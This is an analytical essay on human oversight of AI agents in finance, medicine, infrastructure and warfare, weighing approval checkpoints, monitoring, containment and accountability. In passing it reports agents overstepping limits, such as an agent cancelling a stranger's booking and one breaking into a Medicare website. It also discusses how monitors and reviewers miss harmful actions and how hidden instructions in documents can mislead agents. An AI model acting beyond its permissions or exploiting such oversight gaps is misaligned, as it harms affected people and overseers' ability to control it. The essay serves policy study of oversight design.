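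Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists the types of agent that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. The post, which Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates to 27 January, creates no new requirements. However, the older Rule 3110 already requires a broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business. A broker that lets an agent trade without supervision could break that rule even though the rule does not mention agents. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA now wants firms to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027.

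The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on the Senior Managers Regime. When a firm breaks a rule, this regime lets regulators fine or ban the executive who runs the relevant area if that executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Executives therefore have a strong personal reason to ask what an agent can do before approving its use.

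European rules for automated trading are much more specific. EU Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires firms to set limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach the market. Firms must also have alerts within five seconds of the relevant event and a kill function that cancels all outstanding orders. The regulation doesn't require a person to approve each trade. Trading by an agent that sets the terms of orders with little or no human involvement would fit the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, whatever kind of model the agent uses.

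The collapse of Knight Capital shows why regulators chose limits and a kill function. In August 2012, faulty non-AI software at the American broker sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A firm limit on the total value of orders would have worked even if staff ignored the emails.

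#### OCBC's source-of-wealth agents

Bank of Singapore, the private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents in the slower process of establishing where a wealthy client's money came from before taking the client on. Private banks have to do this partly to avoid helping criminals launder money. In July 2025 MAS fined nine other financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for failings connected with a large money-laundering case. Some of these failings concerned clients' sources of wealth.

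In the system IMDA describes in a case study, agents read a client's tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo that follows the bank's guidelines and benchmarks. Each agent has one narrow job, such as extracting figures, drafting text or checking it, and can start only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the documents, and designated reviewers validate and approve the final memo. The agents make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept the client.

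This is a sensible place to ask for human approval, because a mistake in a draft has no effect until somebody relies on it. The reviewer has time to read the memo and may know things about the client that are not in the documents.

The arrangement protects the bank less well against omissions. Suppose a client declared $3 million in dividends over ten years but bought properties worth $9 million. A reviewer can catch a misstated price by opening the deed, but if the memo leaves out one of the properties, the remaining figures may look consistent and the reviewer may have no reason to look further. A good reviewer would start from a list of the documents the client supplied and check that the memo accounts for each one. IMDA's case study gives no error rates, and the bank would need to measure how often its reviewers make mistakes, because reviewers did badly in the experiments on approval.

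### Medicine

Under a 2016 amendment to the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify.

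The exemption gives developers a reason to show their evidence, which should help doctors who read it. But the exemption depends on what the software is intended to allow, so a busy doctor may still accept every recommendation without checking the basis for any of them. An agent that makes a treatment decision by itself has an even weaker claim to the exemption, because no professional reviews anything before it acts.

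The FDA allows software to work without a clinician's judgement if the developer has tested it for a narrow purpose. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year, and nobody has to interpret the images first. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Testing the program beforehand protects patients, as does limiting it to two answers that both lead to another examination.

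European law treats some autonomous functions as a reason for stricter control. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts therapeutic devices in its highest risk class if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators as examples. A defibrillator would be useless if a cardiologist had to confirm each shock, so the law focuses on proving beforehand that it works. Devices of this kind that rely on AI will also have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

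#### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to test AI products. For the pilot, the office partnered with Doctronic, a startup that offers medical consultations by chatbot. The AI asks the patient about the medicine and their health, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

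Under the original design, the AI could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines but could not start a new treatment. The design excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Doctronic also arranged malpractice insurance to cover the AI's decisions.

Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle that class by itself. That is too few to rule out rare, serious errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

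Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, perhaps because the patient has started another drug that interacts badly with the first. The chance that at least one such case appears among the first 250 is about 22%. If the reviewing doctor recognises only half of these cases, the chance of discovering the problem falls to about 12%. Doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one dangerous case.

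A class can also contain several medicines with different risks. Most of the 250 renewals for blood pressure might be for two popular drugs, which would leave doctors with little evidence about a third that requires regular kidney tests. A safer taper would count renewals of each medicine separately and restart whenever the developer substantially changed the model. It would also check a random sample indefinitely, so that the state could detect a decline after the initial review.

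The pilot may still be a good idea despite these objections. Patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine, and doctors and their staff also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions in bulk. A pharmacist still has to dispense the drug and may notice an interaction. The useful comparison is between the AI's serious errors and those of ordinary renewals, including the harm from late renewals. The AI's rate of agreement with doctors is not enough for this comparison, because it can be very high when most cases are easy.

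Utah can waive only its own rules, so its permission would not replace federal clearance if the FDA considered the software a medical device. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. That would at least require both authorities to examine the same system.

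### Infrastructure

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Under these voluntary principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a use justifies them, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

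The agencies ask for a human in the loop for important decisions, and they hold the operator, not the AI's supplier, ultimately responsible for safety. They also warn against using LLMs to make safety decisions. Their most useful advice is about the design of the system around the AI. For example, they prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection into the plant. The AI may still give bad advice, but it cannot directly control equipment such as valves.

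#### Why a fallback matters more than approval

Equipment can fail faster than a person can react. When a fault occurs on a high-voltage power line, automatic relays typically have to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. An engineer would need longer than that just to notice a warning light, so a person could not approve the action beforehand or press a stop button in time.

Slower processes cause a different problem because an approval can go out of date before it is acted on. Suppose an agent proposes to increase a power station's output because demand is rising, and the engineer takes four minutes to check the figures. By then another station may have come online, making the increase unnecessary even though the figures the engineer checked supported it. To be safe, the control system would have to recheck conditions after the approval and before acting on it.

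Nuclear engineers have dealt with operators' limited reaction time for decades. Under a convention often called the 30-minute rule, they design safety systems to cope with a fault for the first half-hour without any action by the operators. This gives operators time to work out what has happened and prevents a confused or absent operator from immediately making an accident worse.

A safe fallback is often more complicated than switching everything off. A conveyor belt can usually stop, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and a city still needs water if the agent that controls its pumps fails. Something else, such as a conventional controller with fixed settings, has to take over, and it must work without the agent's data or network connection, since either may have caused the failure. The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment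 manually, so an operator has to practise the fallback as well as install it.

#### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from human approval to automatic control of cooling in its data centres. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff decided whether to apply them. Staff found that this took too much effort, so Google let a later version control the equipment directly.

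Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within the safety limits. That comes to 288 decisions a day, which would take a person more than nine and a half hours to review at two minutes each.

Google used several safeguards when it let an AI control data centre cooling. The AI discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. Software checked the remaining actions against limits written by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checked them against a second set. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the cooling to fixed rules. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30%.

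The AI in this case was a specialised program for predicting temperatures and energy use, which is easier to test than an LLM agent with many tools. The stakes were also lower than at a chemical plant, because an overheated server is expensive but rarely dangerous to the public. Even so, the design transfers well to LLM agents and higher-stakes settings. The second set of limits ran on separate equipment at the site, so the AI could not reach the cooling system without passing a check it did not control.

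Human attention remains valuable where physical processes are slow. In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw somebody using the plant's computer remotely to raise the level of sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator reversed the change at once. The plant's safety did not depend on the operator alone, since officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and other alarms should have detected the change before then. Officials initially described the event as a cyberattack, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake.

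### War

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in American weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the target and the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people think it does.

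A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, even if nobody confirms each shot. To support this, the directive requires the weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or seek further instructions from the operator. It also requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

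The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some types, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A missile may arrive before a crew has time to respond, so the military, like a power company, accepts that people can't always react fast enough.

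#### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

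The lack of a text matters because "involved" could mean approving each target, watching a screen, or setting an objective the day before. China's phrase is just as broad and refers to AI in general. Neither government has published a definition of military decisions or a way to check whether the other side complies.

After President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the United States and China both published statements that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions. Neither commitment is verifiable, but the 2024 statements gave each side much more of the other's wording to quote.

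#### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system built by Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

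Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in that strike. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A developer that does not know how its model was used cannot tell whether the person who made the decision had good information or enough time to consider it.

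A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but an officer could have spent much longer on each, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare target lists long before a war. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, which 21 people working continuously could finish in a day. The published figures therefore do not show that the reviews were hurried.

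But when planners approve targets early, their information may be out of date by the time of the attack. A building that had a military use when an analyst examined it may since have become a school. If the press accounts of outdated intelligence are right, another approval would have helped only if the approver had looked for newer evidence. The military could guard against this more reliably by having its software reject any target whose imagery or intelligence is older than a set limit until somebody rechecks it. The software could also block a strike if there is a warning about the target, until a named officer resolves it.

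Directive 3000.09 offers little protection against this kind of failure. It mainly regulates what weapons can do after activation, whereas Maven helps people choose targets. If an officer selects a target and a conventional missile hits it, the missile is not an autonomous weapon, so the directive requires no special review. The law of war still requires the officer to take feasible precautions to verify the target, but how well the officer can do so depends on the information the software presents.

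### Comparing the four domains

The reversibility of errors, the time available and the responsibilities of the people involved vary within each domain as well as between them.

| Domain | Can people reverse an error? | Is there time for review? | Who already carries personal responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A payment sometimes, for a short time; a completed trade rarely | Days for a source-of-wealth memo; almost none for automated trading | Senior managers in Britain; supervisors and compliance staff elsewhere |
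| Medicine | A renewal, until the patient takes the drug; an injury often not | Usually hours or days for a renewal; seconds for a defibrillator | The doctor who prescribes and the pharmacist who dispenses |
| Infrastructure | A changed setting usually; damaged equipment or injuries not | From a fraction of a second to more than a day | Plant managers and engineers, though safety duties often fall on the company |
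| War | A cancelled strike, until launch; deaths never | Months for a planned target; seconds against an incoming missile | The commander and the people who carry out the attack |

Human approval is most useful for planned strikes and source-of-wealth memos. In both, the consequences may be permanent, but there is time to investigate and the reviewer may have facts the software lacks. Approval is least useful for trading, power-line faults and missile defence, where it would come too late. People can still make the important decisions in advance, by setting limits and choosing what happens when the system fails.

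Routine prescription renewals are harder to classify. A doctor has time to review each one, but the pilot is meant to save that time, and most renewals are probably safe. The case for removing the doctor depends on how often serious errors occur, which a review of 250 renewals cannot establish.

Personal responsibility makes people more careful only if they can influence the outcome. A British executive can refuse to deploy a trading agent until it has a tested kill function. An officer whose system supplies an outdated target file without dates has much less chance of preventing a mistake, but may still be blamed for it. Utah's design removes the prescribing doctor from most renewals and provides an insurance policy. The policy can compensate an injured patient, and the insurer has a financial interest in the error rate, but neither the insurer nor the software holds a medical licence that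 could be revoked.

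## Does meeting the conditions make high-stakes use acceptable?

An organisation that meets all three conditions will usually want to conclude that it may use its agent for serious work. That conclusion rests on an argument with five premises, which the official texts imply but do not set out together:

1. Coverage: harmful actions reach a checkpoint or a monitor.
2. Recognition: the person or software there recognises them as harmful.
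3. Interruption: someone or something can stop them in time.
4. Containment: access limits and reversibility keep the damage small when a harmful action gets through.
5. Responsibility: someone who is able to prevent a repeat answers for the harm.

Human oversight stops a harmful action only if a person sees the action, recognizes it as harmful and interrupts it in time. If each step succeeded for 90% of harmful actions, independently of the others, oversight would stop about 73% of them. Containment would have to limit the damage from the other 27%.

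Suppose a welfare agency uses an agent to check benefit claims. The agent can pay a claim, ask for documents or propose suspending a payment that looks fraudulent, and a caseworker approves each suspension. The agency has met the three conditions on paper, but whether it meets each of them in practice could be disputed.

### Harm that never reaches a checkpoint

A checkpoint examines the actions an agent takes, so it can't detect a failure to act. If the welfare agent leaves a valid claim in a queue for three months, the caseworker has no tool call to reject, but the family may fall behind on rent. An agent may also find a way to act that nobody knew about, as the gym agent did when it cancelled a stranger's booking.

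The best response is to build the checks into the benefits database, which can block any suspension that a caseworker hasn't approved and alert a manager to every claim older than 14 days. These checks make coverage realistic inside the agency's own systems, but they don't protect outsiders. To do that, the agency would also have to block the agent from other organisations' websites or route all its traffic to them through a gateway the agency controls.

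### When reviewers make decisions worse

The premise that people or automated checks will recognize a dangerous action has the most evidence against it. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and automated checks do badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Some harm also can't be detected by looking at a single action. IMDA warns that pricing agents at different companies could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being instructed to collude. A reviewer at one of the companies would see only ordinary price changes.

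Critics of human review argue that it can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time, so a person who always overrides it will introduce many more errors than they correct.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) provides some of the clearest recent evidence that human oversight can make decisions less accurate. Participants who tried to detect deception with the help of a 90% accurate model were right only 76% of the time, when following the model would have given them about 89%. Other participants used a much weaker model and scored 57%, which was not a significant improvement on the model alone. Giving participants information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not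 solve the problem. Detecting lies in a laboratory is very different from approving payments, but In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in radiology and baggage screening.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loose claims about humans in the loop, summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, but combining them brought gains where the AI did not outperform people. The objection to relying on human oversight therefore becomes stronger as models improve.

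#### A better way to combine judgements

In most of these studies, people see the AI's answer before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a human tiebreaker settles any disagreement. This procedure outperformed showing people the AI's answer in all ten datasets. It also outperformed AI advice with explanations, except where the people were no more accurate than chance.

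Beating the usual arrangement is a lower bar than beating the AI alone. For yes-or-no decisions, let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their errors are independent. The procedure gives the right answer when the person and the AI are both right, or when they disagree and the tiebreaker is right:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

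This exceeds *a* only while *a* is below *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), which gives the following limits:

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the AI does better alone |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Skilled reviewers can therefore improve even a very accurate system, while mediocre ones soon do more harm than good. The real limits are probably lower, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. If the caseworker and the agent both rely on a misfiled bank statement, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study what they call correlation neglect, people's tendency to treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence.

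People can still fail to correct an agent's errors when they review only the cases it is uncertain about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, only 46 of them correctly. A form of help called top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Seeing the model's outputs directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. This is another reason to have staff decide before they see the agent's answer.

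Average accuracy also doesn't fully measure what review achieves. A caseworker who delays twenty fraud investigations by a day but prevents one wrongful eviction may have lowered the agency's accuracy and still done more good than harm. A system that scores 99% on ordinary claims could score far worse once an attacker hides instructions in the documents. The accuracy objection is a convincing argument against routine approval of everything an agent does, but a much weaker argument for removing people from rare decisions with severe consequences.

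### Slowing actions down and limiting the loss

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, which could leave people too little time to interrupt them. But many decisions don't have to take effect immediately. The welfare agency could notify claimants of a suspension at once and wait 14 days before stopping the money. During that time a claimant, who knows the facts better than anyone at the agency, could point out a mistake. The Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains. However, the agency would go on paying real fraudsters for those two weeks, and operators of power lines and missile defences cannot wait at all.

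Containment raises the question of whether losses must be small for the agency or for each person affected. Suppose the agency limits its agent to suspending 200 payments a week, each worth $300. If every suspension were wrong, the week's total would be $60,000, which is trivial for a national welfare budget. But a household without savings might need its $300 for the rent, and repaying the money later would not undo an eviction.

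A better limit would depend on how much loss the affected person can bear. The agency could keep paying while it investigates and recover the money only if it confirms fraud. The organisation that chose to use the agent would then bear most of the cost of a mistake, so it would have more reason to find out how often the agent is wrong. An organisation cannot take on the loss in this way when a mistake kills someone or leaks their medical record.

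### Who answers for the harm

IMDA divides the companies and people behind an agent into model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers and end users. In the welfare case, several of them could have prevented a wrongful suspension, and each could change something different:

| Party | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model reads financial documents |
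| System provider | The evidence the agent must find before it proposes a suspension |
| Welfare agency | Whether the agent may propose suspensions at all, and how many cases each caseworker gets |
| Caseworker | How carefully to read this case, in the time available |

The caseworker has the least control over the system, but it is the caseworker's name that appears on the approval.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

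The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's main examples. The control room did not directly display the amount of cooling water in the reactor, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They wrongly believed the reactor had too much water and switched off emergency pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that helped start the accident, but chose not to shut the reactor down. Early headlines blamed human error for the accident.

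Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, its pilots had to take over suddenly from automation that normally did most of the flying. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Investigators also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver may deserve some of the blame and still have received too much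 of it.

Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the harm emerged slowly, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the overdoses became news. The technicians also had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned.

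This comparison is worrying for people who approve agents' actions. An approval prompt records that the reviewer saw and approved the action, but not whether they had the time or information to judge it. After an accident, a log of approvals could make the reviewer look far more in control than they were.

#### Matching blame to control

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, and the law may reach a different result. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people who suffer injury or certain property damage from a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive would not help a claimant whose only loss was a suspended payment. Compensation also may not prevent further accidents, since a company can pay for one without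 changing the system that caused it.

Organisations can assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore did so for agents that draft internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use and suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, an internal AI team builds and monitors the system, and users review the drafts. Dividing responsibility this way is better than relying on users alone, but it works only if the owner has real power over the system.

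*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers two tests of that power. A system passes the "tracking" test if its behaviour responds to human reasons, and the "tracing" test if the person named as responsible understands the system and can change it. The welfare agency could apply a simple version of the tracing test by checking whether, after a wrongful suspension, the named person could remove the agent's power to propose suspensions that same afternoon. If the caseworker cannot, the agency should name the official who can. The premise of responsibility is probably the easiest of the five to satisfy, because it depends mainly on management decisions. Managers may still have little incentive to make those decisions, since the present arrangement often protects them.

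### Green's objection to the argument as a whole

Even if all five premises were true, the use might still be wrong, because the argument doesn't address whether the task is legitimate or whether an agent does it better than the alternatives. Green (2021) makes this point in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and also disputes the recognition premise. Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The policies then cause harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

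Detroit's use of facial recognition illustrates both complaints. Police arrested a man after an incorrect match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, but he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Having an investigator involved had helped to justify using the system, and it later gave the department someone to discipline. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigator, and would ban police facial recognition even if it were accurate.

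Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and then it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the use crosses no ethical red line, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on human discretion. If people are to supervise the algorithm, the agency would test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Cambridge,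 Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

This approach would probably let the welfare agent do tasks that take little discretion, such as checking whether a form is complete. Deciding whether a bereaved claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline takes a lot of discretion, so the default would be to leave that decision to a person.

Green's evidence mostly concerns scores and predictions, and it predates today's agents. Newer work largely supports the demand for testing. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studied why experts miss AI errors complains that human oversight is assumed to work "instead of being tested". The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills is a significant exception, because social workers using an algorithm achieved better results for children. The trial is also the kind of evidence Green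 wants agencies to produce.

The public vote is the weaker part of the proposal. A private hospital or bank has no city council to hold the vote, though its regulator could review the same evidence. A vote can also legitimise a bad system, particularly when the people it harms are an unpopular minority.

### Waiting, grading or relying on intervention

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would keep agents to low-risk tasks for now. They have a strong argument for waiting, which is that nobody can yet test an agent well enough to know whether the premises hold. They say gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. An agent can also act differently when given identical prompts, so passing a test is limited evidence of how it will behave later. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all, since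 eliminating an unnecessary process may be safer than automating it.

The agencies never define maturity, so an organisation could wait forever or stop waiting whenever it suits. Waiting also harms people if the welfare agency has a backlog that an agent could clear.

People cannot review everything, so IMDA would have them review the actions that could do the most harm and leave the rest to automated monitoring. This is the most practical of the rival positions, and any organisation with more than a few agents will end up doing something similar. Its weakness is that the deployer assesses the risks itself. A welfare agency under pressure to cut costs might call a suspension reversible because it can restore the payment, but a claimant facing eviction would disagree.

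Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study that it is too early to prescribe particular forms of oversight. It said that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, so rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The study found that experienced users interrupt more often. It also reports that between August and December 2025, the success rate of Anthropic's agent on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

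Those figures could reflect good oversight, but they could also reflect a better model that needed less help. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it. A caseworker cannot test a suspension before imposing it. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the company expects the move away from approvals to be slower or to take a different form. The case for intervention over approval is therefore strongest in programming, and Anthropic has shown much less about the high-stakes fields where regulators most want approval.

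### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would restrict what developers build as well as how organisations use it. They divide systems into five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to a fully autonomous agent, which can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". In their view, less autonomous agents, which leave people some control, seem to offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

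Mitchell and colleagues' best argument is about the limits of containment. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions an agent has, so they can block a dangerous one, such as sending data to outsiders. An agent that writes new code can keep adding functions its developers never considered, and guardrails cover only what people foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms from giving up human control entirely and no clear benefit.

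They support this with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident shows the value of human judgement, but it shows at least as clearly the value of a second, independent source of information, without which those people would have had little to go on.

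The definition also makes many agents hard to classify. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code, so the table of levels would class them as fully autonomous. But the wording about predefined constraints would exclude an agent in a secure test environment. The classification then depends largely on whether the environment is really secure, which an organisation should not assume, as the agent that broke into the Medicare website shows.

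Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and cannot override them. Such methods could reassure them about powerful agents that remain under some human control, but they would probably still reject full autonomy. They hold that people should always keep some control, even over a future system with general human-level abilities.

### What evidence would change these positions

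Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish, and some is about which uses are right.

| Position | What it disputes | Evidence that should move its holders |
|---|---|---|
| Green: justify the use first | Recognition, and whether the conclusion follows | Tests showing that the actual staff catch errors and improve outcomes; none would justify a use that violates rights |
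| Australian Signals Directorate and partners: wait | That anyone can yet show recognition and containment to be reliable | Evaluations that accurately predict how agents behave after deployment |
| IMDA: grade oversight by risk | That coverage requires a person to review every action | Audits finding serious harm among actions that organisations had graded as low-risk |
| Anthropic: protect the ability to intervene | That coverage requires prescribed approvals | Trials outside programming in which prior approval prevents more harm than live monitoring |
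| Mitchell and colleagues: no full autonomy | Containment and interruption, once an agent can write its own way around limits | Proof that an agent cannot override its constraints, though only for agents under some human control |
| Critics of human review | Recognition by people, where the system is more accurate | Trials in which reviewers reduce serious harm compared with the system alone |

A well-designed trial could provide evidence on several of these disputes. The welfare agency could take past claims whose correct outcomes are now known and randomly assign them to four groups: the agent alone, caseworkers alone, caseworkers who approve the agent's proposals, and caseworkers who judge independently of the agent, with a tiebreaker for disagreements. It would count wrongful suspensions and missed fraud separately, because they harm different people. Ohio State University's *How AI support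 can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' recommendation to evaluate people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. The agency should therefore repeat the trial with a deliberately unreliable version of the agent. Using past claims would keep the trial from depriving anyone of money, but staff may review a case less carefully if they know it is closed.
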